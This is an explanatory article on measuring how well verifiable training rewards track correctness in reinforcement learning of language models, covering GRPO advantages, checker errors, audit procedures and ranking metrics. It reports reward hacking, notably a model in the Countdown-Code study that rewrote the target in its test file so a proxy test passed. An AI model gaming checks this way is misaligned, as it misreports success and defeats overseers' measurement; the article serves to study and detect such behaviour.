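# Reward-correctness alignment in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: how it is measured and when it can be trusted

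## What is compared: the training reward, correctness and the policy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a large language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models. Its method kept the usual loop for training on human preferences but replaced the learned preference model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then made the approach famous. In that paper, a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that used only fixed rules to assign rewards.

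The training reward is the score that the learning algorithm raises, however it is computed. Correctness is whether an answer is right by the standard the designer cares about, written c = 1 for right and c = 0 for wrong. Reward-correctness alignment is the degree to which the training reward gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones. This alignment can be high on a set of answers collected beforehand and then fall once a model trains to raise that reward, partly because of the training loop itself.

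### One prompt through the loop

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. An example prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. Each training step samples several answers, called rollouts, from the policy, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The example uses a group of four. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 rollouts per question, with 32 questions in each step.

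Suppose the four rollouts end in 408, 408.0, 398 and 418, and the scorer gives 1 to an exact match with the string "408" and 0 to everything else. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the rewards of all G rollouts in the group. In the example m is 0.25 and s is 0.433, so the first rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The policy's parameters θ then move a small step in the direction

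$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of rollout $y_i$ given the prompt x. This is the simplified update in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It pushes up the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and pushes down the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full algorithm also clips large steps and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Then the loop samples again from the changed policy.

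But 408.0 was a right answer. The last column below gives the advantages that a reward equal to correctness would have produced.

| Rollout ends in | Correctness c | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Advantage if reward were c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 408 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 408.0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 398 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 418 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

One scoring mistake changes all four advantages, because the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. The update penalizes 408.0 exactly as much as 398.

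### Only differences inside the group count

Adding 5 to every reward in a group raises the mean by 5, so no advantage changes. Multiplying every reward by 10 also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows tenfold. With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantages depend only on the share p of the group that passes. Each passing rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a bonus for agreement among answers that could shift the reward gap between right and wrong answers by at most 0.25, against a correctness gap of 1. In groups with only two reward values, normalisation removed even that shift. The bonus made no difference beyond the variation between random seeds.

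If every rollout in the group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group". When each rollout passes independently with probability p, a group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For 16 rollouts, that is about 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) therefore samples extra prompts and discards those with silent groups. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Without that division, the size of the gap between rewards affects the advantages again, but a constant added to every reward in the group still cancels.

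So a scorer could look good across a whole dataset by giving high marks to every answer on easy prompts and low marks to every answer on hard ones, but the policy would learn nothing from those marks.

Because the advantage is relative to the group, a wrong answer can also have a positive advantage. Four wrong answers with partial credit of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training reinforces the least bad of them. *The Peril of Preference* (2025) treats this as a flaw in GRPO and proposes a minimum baseline, below which no answer can earn a positive advantage. A milder version occurs in DeepSeek-R1, whose training reward added a format reward, with equal weight, to the accuracy reward. In a group of four wrong answers where only one puts its reasoning inside the required tags, that one has an advantage of +1.73, the same as the lone 408 above. This is probably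 harmless, since the format reward stops affecting the advantage once every rollout in the group has the right format.

### What stands in for correctness

The simplest stand-in for correctness is answer matching, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. It tends to reject correct answers written in a different form, as it did with 408.0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The key may also be wrong.

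For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

When no rule is adequate, a second language model can act as a judge that approves or rejects each answer. Judges handle unusual wording better than rules do, but Gupta and Joshi report that some will approve a response consisting of a single colon. A learned scorer is a network trained on labelled examples to output a number, and its scores are least reliable on answers unlike those examples. DeepSeekMath used one in the original version of GRPO. A year later, DeepSeek stopped using learned scorers for reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1 because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

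Intrinsic rewards are based on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, with no outside standard. *TTRL* (2025) uses the most common answer in a group of rollouts as the label and rewards the rollouts that match it. If most rollouts end in 398, those rollouts earn the reward even if 398 is wrong.

"Verifiable" best describes answer matching and unit tests, and for a while developers took it to mean that such checks were safe. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". But a fixed rule can give the same wrong verdict every time. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute this assumption of safety to the objectivity of programmatic signals, and argue that these signals are also narrow.

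The standard of correctness is also a choice. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct rollouts, cut off the last tenth of the reasoning, and had the model finish again from that point. The shorter the original rollout, the less often the new endings were correct, which suggests that some short right answers were guesses. The answer checker was nearly perfect, so the rewards contain almost no errors if c means "the final answer is right", but many are wrong if c means "the reasoning supports the answer". Here, c refers to the final answer unless stated otherwise.

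### Alignment belongs to three things together

Reward-correctness alignment therefore depends on the reward, the reference check (the procedure that decides c when someone audits the reward) and the distribution of answers on which the two are compared. A metric can then summarise how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones. For graded scores, a common choice is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. For pass-or-fail rewards, one option is Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

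The reference check must use information that the reward lacks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a checker that accepts every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. They prove that the complete training record, including prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients, has the same probability distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the reward, so no monitor that reads only this record can tell the two cases apart. Reference checks can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were right.

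The distribution of answers matters just as much. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers rejected by a verifier without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger.

"Reward-correctness alignment" is not a standard term, and no paper appears to have fixed its meaning. Papers measure much the same thing under other names:

- *ARCHER* (2026) has "correlation with correctness", computed between each family of rewards and a right-or-wrong indicator, alongside an AUROC for each family.
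- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses "confidence-correctness alignment", for rewards built on the model's own confidence.
- *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses plain "alignment", but for the agreement between training credit and a reference estimate of that credit, which is a different comparison.

Work on majority voting distinguishes label accuracy, how often the voted answer is right, from reward accuracy, how often a rollout receives the reward that the true answer would have given it. The two can differ widely. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71% on AIME 2024. The gap arises because wrong answers often differ from one another. When the label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a low reward, which the paper calls a "lucky reward".

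Reward accuracy can be high even when the reward favors a wrong answer. Suppose that one of 16 rollouts is correct, three agree on the same wrong number, and the other twelve each give a different wrong number. The vote picks the wrong number that three rollouts share, yet 12 of the 16 rewards match those the true answer would have given, so reward accuracy is 75%. The three rollouts that gave the winning number each have an advantage of +2.08, while the correct rollout has −0.48. The AUROC for this group is 0.4, which is worse than chance.

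### Passive measurement and measurement under optimisation

Alignment can be measured passively, on answers from a policy that was not trained on the reward, or under optimisation, on answers from a policy that is being trained to raise it.

Passive measurement takes little compute, since one set of answers can test any number of candidate rewards. *GRACE-DS* (2026), which presents an environment for data-science agents, rescored the same 3,360 recorded attempts under several weightings of the reward. It also stress-tested the reward by prompting agents to maximise it. This raised the reward marginally at most and lowered quality on hidden tests. The prompts shift the answers towards what the reward favours, but the stress test still counts as passive by the definition above because no training took place. It is also a much weaker search for high-reward answers than thousands of gradient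 steps.

The two kinds of measurement can disagree even when the scorer never changes. Suppose a checker for arithmetic prompts accepts any response that contains the right number, but the designer counts a response as correct only if it commits to that number. At the start of training, the checker accepts 40% of rollouts, and 5% of those list dozens of candidate numbers without committing to one. So 38% of rollouts are correct, and the checker accepts about 3% of the wrong ones. It would do well in a passive audit at this point. But a long enough list passes almost every time, while a response that gives a single answer passes only when that answer is right, so lists tend to earn positive advantages. Later in training, the checker accepts 90% of rollouts, and 70% of those are lists. Only 27% of rollouts are now correct, and the checker accepts 86% of the wrong ones.

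The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Moya and colleagues. If p is the share of rollouts accepted and q is the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong, the average reward is p and the average correctness is p(1 − q). Training on the reward raises p regardless of how q changes.

With intrinsic rewards, the scoring also changes during training, because it depends on the policy's own answers or confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares majority-vote training with training on true answers. The two perform similarly at first, but later the majority-vote reward keeps rising while accuracy on validation problems falls.

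Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these audits understate how often a policy in training produces errors it can exploit, but say no study has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is training that raises the reward while correctness falls, as in the example of the lists. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, before RLVR had a name. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, one the proxy and the other the true objective. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ such that

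$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure and is a loss by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if plans can be random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner, whereas always cleaning just the attic gets a higher proxy reward of 1 but is worth only 1.

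Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A language model is a stochastic policy because it samples its answers, so an imperfect checker is unlikely to be unhackable in their sense. But their definition is deliberately strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. The practical question for a particular checker is therefore whether training from a given starting model will move towards answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

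## How agreement is recorded during a training run

The direct way to learn whether training is moving towards a checker's mistakes is to audit the policy while it trains. An audit compares the training reward with a separate judgement of correctness, on fresh answers from the current policy:

1. Before training, choose a set of prompts whose right answers someone has confirmed, and keep the set fixed.
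2. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy's parameters at some training step, and sample several rollouts per prompt from it. Use the same sampling settings and length limit as in training, because changing either one changes the distribution of answers.
3. Score every rollout with the code that computes the training reward. Store the score itself, not the advantage.
4. Run the reference check on the same rollouts and store its verdict, c.
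5. Compute agreement from the pairs of reward and verdict.
6. Repeat at intervals on the same prompts.

Only the audit at step 0 is a passive measurement, since every later one is taken under optimisation. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Two readings can show that alignment fell, but not when. In one experiment they survey, five of ten runs trained against a judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. These took over within about 170 steps, so an audit every 500 steps would have detected the collapse far too late.

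Sampling takes fairly little compute. An audit of 100 prompts with eight rollouts each needs 800 rollouts, while a single training step in DeepSeek-R1 used 512. The reference check can take much more work, especially if people do it.

### What to keep for each rollout

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for analysing evaluations. Its input has one row per answer, with columns for the question, model, score and sample number. An audit can use the same layout with a second score and a few extra fields.

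| Field | Why keep it |
| --- | --- |
| Training step, prompt and sample number | Needed for within-group metrics and for error bars |
| Full text of the rollout | Allows a better reference check later |
| Training reward, with each component | Separates an accuracy reward from, say, a format reward |
| Extracted answer | Helps to locate errors in extraction or comparison |
| Reference verdict: right, wrong or none | Keeps crashes apart from rejections |
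| Whether the rollout hit the length limit or declined to answer | Both would otherwise look like ordinary wrong answers |
| Version and settings of both checkers | Different settings can give different verdicts |

The average reward and average correctness give only a range for how many wrong answers the reward accepts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tracks the average majority-vote reward beside the average true reward and treats divergence between them as a sign of reward hacking. It also logs reward accuracy, which uses each rollout's reward and correctness together. If the average reward is higher than the average correctness, the reward must be accepting some wrong answers. Suppose the reward accepts 60% of rollouts and 50% are correct. Accepted errors then make up between 10% and 50% of all rollouts, reaching 50% if the reward accepts every wrong answer and only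 a fifth of the right ones. If both averages are 50%, accepted errors could make up anything from none to half of the rollouts.

Raw rows also let researchers redo an audit whose reference check was faulty. The study mentioned earlier, whose supposedly wrong labels included right answers, is *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Other studies had suggested that models could learn about as well from wrong answer keys as from clean ones. After Zhu and Kang corrected the labels, a model trained on wrong keys did 8–10% worse.

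### The reference check must not share the reward's mistakes

Suppose the training reward and the reference check both require an exact match with "408". Both reject 408.0, and they agree on every other answer too. AUROC and Youden's J therefore equal 1 at every checkpoint that has both accepted and rejected answers, however the policy otherwise behaves.

A second program can't catch an error in the answer key if it reads the same key. Both programs will accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Language-model judges can make the same mistakes even when they share no code. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes.

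*Countdown-Code* is a training environment built to keep the two scores apart. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, start from an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains a test. The model returns edited versions of both, and the environment computes two scores:

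- The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. Training uses this score, plus a basic format reward.
- The true reward is 1 if the submitted expression solves the original problem. Training never uses it.

In one example, the model had to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, changed the target in the file to 175, and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The test passed, so the proxy reward was 1. Running the returned files again would have given the same reward. The true reward was 0 because it was computed from a copy of the problem that the model couldn't edit.

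Khalifa and colleagues trained on 4,000 problems with eight rollouts per prompt and kept 1,000 problems for validation. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the files. The team then took models that had not learned to do so and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, selected by proxy reward. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. During reinforcement learning, two of the models reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and their true reward fell. When the team used the true reward to remove the cheats before fine-tuning one of these models, hacking stayed near zero.

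*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also computes an exact reward, alongside seven deliberately degraded checkers. One of them scores only the final decision, not the reasons the model cites for it. Given two texts of different quality, it scores the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Most real tasks have no exact true reward. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to ordinary coding problems, they used a language model as a monitor to identify cheating and compared its labels with human ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. On one set of solutions, raw agreement was 96% but kappa was only 0.60, so raw agreement can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. They also designed the monitor to ignore programs that passed the visible tests despite ordinary bugs. That is reasonable for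 measuring cheating, but an audit of reward-correctness alignment should count those programs, because they are incorrect and still earn the reward.

### Reference checks make mistakes too

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit of mathematics checkers mentioned earlier, needs no trusted judge. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. A checker errs if it rejects a rewrite that preserves the meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop after a fraction, or accepts one that changes the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number. For a third class of rewrites, the correct verdict depends on what the checker claims to handle, and Xin reported those results separately. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in all.

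| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got any verdict | Largest source of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
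| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The last two rows show the same open-source library with different settings, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs. The percentages in the table aren't perfectly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it judged, and all its failures in the table were cases where it returned no verdict. An audit that recorded those cases as c = 0 would mark right answers wrong. One that dropped them would lose entire types of problem, such as those with set-valued answers, for which the cascade never returned a verdict. The cascade also accepted some wrong answers, because its numeric comparison tolerates a relative error of 0.01%. Of the off-by-one answers it judged, it accepted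 all those where the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none where the reference was smaller.

The audit shows that a standard checker with its default settings can be a poor reference. Xin did no training, and these figures are not error rates for a real training run, because a policy doesn't produce the rewrites in equal proportions.

Errors in the reference can create a false trend. Suppose the training reward is always correct, and the reference check wrongly rejects 10% of right answers but makes no other mistakes. When 50 of every 100 rollouts are right, the reference labels 55 wrong, including 5 that are right. The reward accepts those 5, so its apparent false positive rate is 9%. Later in training, when 90 of every 100 rollouts are right, the reference labels 19 wrong, including 9 that are right, and the apparent rate rises to 47%. Measured alignment gets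 much worse, even though the reward is still always correct and the policy has improved.

Human labels help, but collecting them takes work. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had at least two people label each answer and brought in a third when they disagreed. Against these labels, the best language-model judge was 95.8% accurate. Math-Verify averaged 45.9%, which is less than the 50% a checker would have scored by rejecting everything, since half the answers were correct. Its accuracy was 83.6% on numbers and 8.6% on free-form text. On a harder set of answers, on which strong judges had disagreed, no judge was more than 72.6% accurate.

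A reasonable compromise is to run an automatic check on every rollout, then have people review the cases where the check disagrees with the reward, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Without that sample, reviewers would miss the cases where both are wrong.

### How wide the error bars are

Eight rollouts for one prompt are not independent tests of the checker, because a reference answer in an unusual form may make the checker reject every correct rollout. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the usual standard error is wrong when it pools several answers to the same question. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

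*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), also by Xin, uses real rollouts to estimate the correlation between checker errors in the same group at 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Prompt difficulty may explain part of this correlation, but the cause doesn't matter when calculating an error bar.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect:

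$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation within a prompt. Dividing the number of rollouts by D gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

Suppose the reward and the reference agree on 90% of rollouts in an audit of 100 prompts with eight rollouts each. If ρ is 0.53 for these disagreements too, D is 4.71, and the 800 rollouts give about as much information as 170 independent ones. The 95% interval is then roughly 85.5% to 94.5%. Treating all 800 as independent would give an interval of 87.9% to 92.1%, less than half as wide.

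| Audit | Rollouts | Margin if rollouts were independent | Margin allowing for prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 prompts × 1 | 100 | ±5.9 points | ±5.9 points |
| 100 prompts × 8 | 800 | ±2.1 points | ±4.5 points |
| 100 prompts × 16 | 1,600 | ±1.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| 200 prompts × 8 | 1,600 | ±1.5 points | ±3.2 points |

So extra money is better spent on prompts than on more rollouts for the same prompts.

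The interval for the false positive rate is wider still, because only wrong answers count toward it. Suppose 160 of the 800 rollouts are wrong, four from each of 40 prompts, and the reward accepts 10% of those wrong answers. With the same correlation, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 17.5%.

For metrics without a simple formula, such as AUROC, the usual method is a bootstrap over prompts. Each resample draws 100 prompts at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the rollouts of each prompt drawn. The metric is recomputed on each of a few thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling individual rollouts instead would again assume that rollouts of the same prompt are independent. The library by Chandrahas includes the bootstrap over prompts.

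Even 100 independent questions is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which standard 95% intervals at that size contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage. The standard formula is useless when an audit finds no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If none of 100 independent wrong answers was accepted, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0 to 3.7%.

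Comparisons between checkpoints should use the change on each prompt, since hard prompts tend to stay hard. But reusing the same prompts can make a training curve look more certain than it is, because the curve shows the noise from sampling new answers but not the noise from choosing those prompts (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that another 100 prompts would give the same result. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise from sampling answers. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on 500 coding tasks, averaging over five checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. In an audit, however, this averaging would blur a sudden start to reward hacking.

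### Training prompts, held-out prompts and benchmarks

Audits on training prompts show which mistakes the updates are reinforcing, and they can reuse rollouts already generated for training. These rollouts should be taken before any filtering. DAPO, for example, filters out groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, so if a policy has learned a trick that always passes on some prompt, those rollouts are removed. Results on training prompts can also overstate the policy's ability, because it may have memorised the answers.

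Held-out prompts, drawn from the same source but never used for updates, show whether a behaviour carries over to new problems. An audit of these prompts alone can miss a fault in particular training items, such as one wrong answer key or one weak set of unit tests, even if the policy is exploiting it heavily. It makes sense to audit the training and held-out prompts with the same reference check. If agreement falls only on the training prompts, item-specific faults are a likely cause.

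A benchmark score estimates correctness using the benchmark's own grader and normally doesn't involve the training reward, so it can't show whether the reward agrees with correctness. A policy's benchmark score can rise while the reward accepts more and more wrong answers on the training prompts.

A model's benchmark score may not reflect its correctness on new problems. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, and on none from AIME 2025. This suggests that it had seen many of the older problems in training. Evaluation settings also affect the score. One model's reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 fell to 30.9% when Tu and colleagues evaluated it under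 standardised conditions.

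## Ranking metrics: does the reward place correct answers above wrong ones?

Once an audit has stored a reward and a correctness verdict for every rollout, a ranking metric can summarize them in one number. It measures whether correct answers score above wrong ones, and the size of the scores mostly doesn't affect it. There are several ranking metrics, and they can give very different results for the same group of answers.

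### What each metric counts

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. For $n_+$ right answers with rewards $r_i$ and $n_-$ wrong answers with rewards $r_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j]\right).$$

AUROC is 1 if the reward scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0 if it scores every wrong answer above every correct one. A constant reward has an AUROC of 0.5, as does a random one on average. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score threshold for accepting an answer varies, and the area under it equals the formula above.

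In the earlier exact-match example, 408 and 408.0 were right, 398 and 418 were wrong, and only 408 earned a reward. Of the four right–wrong pairs, the reward orders two correctly and ties the other two, so AUROC is 0.75.

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher. Ties count as failures, so the same group gets 0.5, whereas it would get 1 if tied pairs were left out. A pass-or-fail reward produces many ties, so its pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

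Rank correlation compares the order of the rewards with the order of the verdicts. One common version is Kendall's tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_c N_r}}$$

Here C and D are the numbers of correctly ordered and misordered pairs, $N_c$ is the number of pairs with different verdicts, and $N_r$ is the number with different rewards. The maximum of tau-b depends on how many answers are right. If eight rollouts all have different rewards and every right answer outscores every wrong one, tau-b is 0.76 when four are right and 0.50 when seven are. It can therefore fall during training just because the policy has improved, whereas AUROC would stay at 1.

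Advantage correlation is the Pearson correlation, within one group, between the advantages computed from the reward r and those computed from c. It equals the correlation between r and c because GRPO only shifts and rescales the rewards in a group. If this correlation is ρ and a fraction p of the group's answers are correct, the correct answers have an average advantage of $\rho\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. When ρ is negative, training lowers the probability of correct answers on average.

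Top-1 accuracy, also called best-of-n accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring of n answers is correct. If several answers tie for first place, the convention is to pick one at random. Papers often report the gain over a single attempt, because the raw figure also depends on n and on how good the policy is.

A second group, of eight rollouts, shows how far these metrics can diverge. Four are correct and score 0.6 each, three are wrong and score 0.5 each, and one is wrong but scores 1.0.

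| Metric | Exact-match group | Group with one high-scoring error | What the metric ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | Scale, spacing, calibration, order among right answers or among wrong ones |
| Strict pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | The same as AUROC |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.58 | 0.46 | Scale, spacing, calibration |
| Advantage correlation | 0.58 | −0.08 | Scale and any constant added to all rewards |
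| Top-1 accuracy | 1 | 0 | Everything below first place |

The two groups have the same AUROC but would produce very different training updates. In the second group, the high-scoring error has an advantage of +2.52, the other wrong answers have −0.73 each, and every right answer has −0.08. The update would mainly make that high-scoring error more likely.

A reward is calibrated if its scores match the chance that an answer is right, so that 70% of the answers scoring 0.7 are right. Squaring every score would ruin calibration but change no metric in the table except advantage correlation, the only one that depends on how far apart the scores are.

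### Pooling prompts can reverse the result

AUROC also depends on which answers go into the comparison. Suppose a reward scores eight answers to an easy prompt and eight to a hard one:

| Prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 7, each scoring 0.8 | 1, scoring 0.9 | 0 |
| Hard | 1, scoring 0.2 | 7, each scoring 0.3 | 0 |

Pooling the prompts gives eight right answers and eight wrong ones, or 64 right-wrong pairs. The reward orders 49 of them correctly, and each of those pairs has a right answer to the easy prompt and a wrong answer to the hard one. Pooled AUROC is therefore 49/64, or 0.77, which looks respectable even though within-group AUROC is 0.

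Since GRPO compares answers only within a group, the wrong answer to the easy prompt has an advantage of +2.65 and each right one has −0.38. On the hard prompt, the right answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong one has +0.38. Training therefore makes every right answer less likely and every wrong answer more likely.

Pooled AUROC can also be low when within-group AUROC is perfect. If the right answers to the easy prompt scored 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2, while the right answer to the hard prompt scored 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8, within-group AUROC would be 1 but pooled AUROC would be only 15/64, or 0.23. Pooled AUROC is useful for deciding whether to trust an isolated answer, but it is a poor guide to what GRPO will reinforce.

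Within-group AUROC is defined only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so an average should be reported with the number of groups it excludes. Those groups may still affect training, as in the earlier example of partial credit for wrong answers.

AUROC is also very noisy for single groups. When one of eight answers is correct, a reward that ranks at random has an AUROC of 0 in an eighth of groups and 1 in another eighth. When four of the eight are correct, its AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.22.

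### Two scorers with the same best-of-n gain

Software engineering provides a practical example of metrics giving conflicting results. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained language models to score a coding agent's attempts at fixing real software issues. The scorer reads the full record of an attempt and the resulting code change, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes, resolved" rather than "no". The training labels came from running tests.

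The team wanted a scorer that would work both for choosing among finished attempts and as a reward in reinforcement learning. They evaluated scorers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, with 32 attempts per task. Two early scorers looked almost equally good at picking the best attempt:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from choosing the best of 32 | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
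| AUROC | 0.095 higher than B | 0.095 lower than A |
| Calibration error | About a third of B's | About three times A's |
| Result as the training reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |
| Training examples | 20,000, two resolved per unresolved | 20,000, one resolved per four unresolved |
| Source of examples | A mix of models and datasets | Off-policy attempts from one dataset |

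Calibration error here is the expected calibration error (ECE). Attempts are grouped into ten bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of resolved attempts, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin.

Best-of-n accuracy can miss a large difference in ranking because it depends only on the top-ranked answer, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the answers. Suppose two scorers rank the same eight answers, four right and four wrong. One puts all four right answers first, and the other puts one right answer first, then the four wrong ones, then the other three right answers. Both pick a right answer, but their AUROCs are 1 and 0.25.

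The experiment is good evidence that a scorer can improve best-of-n selection and still be unsuitable as a training reward. It is weaker evidence that the AUROC gap caused the collapse, because the scorers also differed in calibration and training data. Shum and colleagues found elsewhere that the ratio of resolved to unresolved examples affects calibration far more than it affects AUROC. On attempts by one agent model, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8 lowered AUROC from 0.805 to 0.778 and raised calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349.

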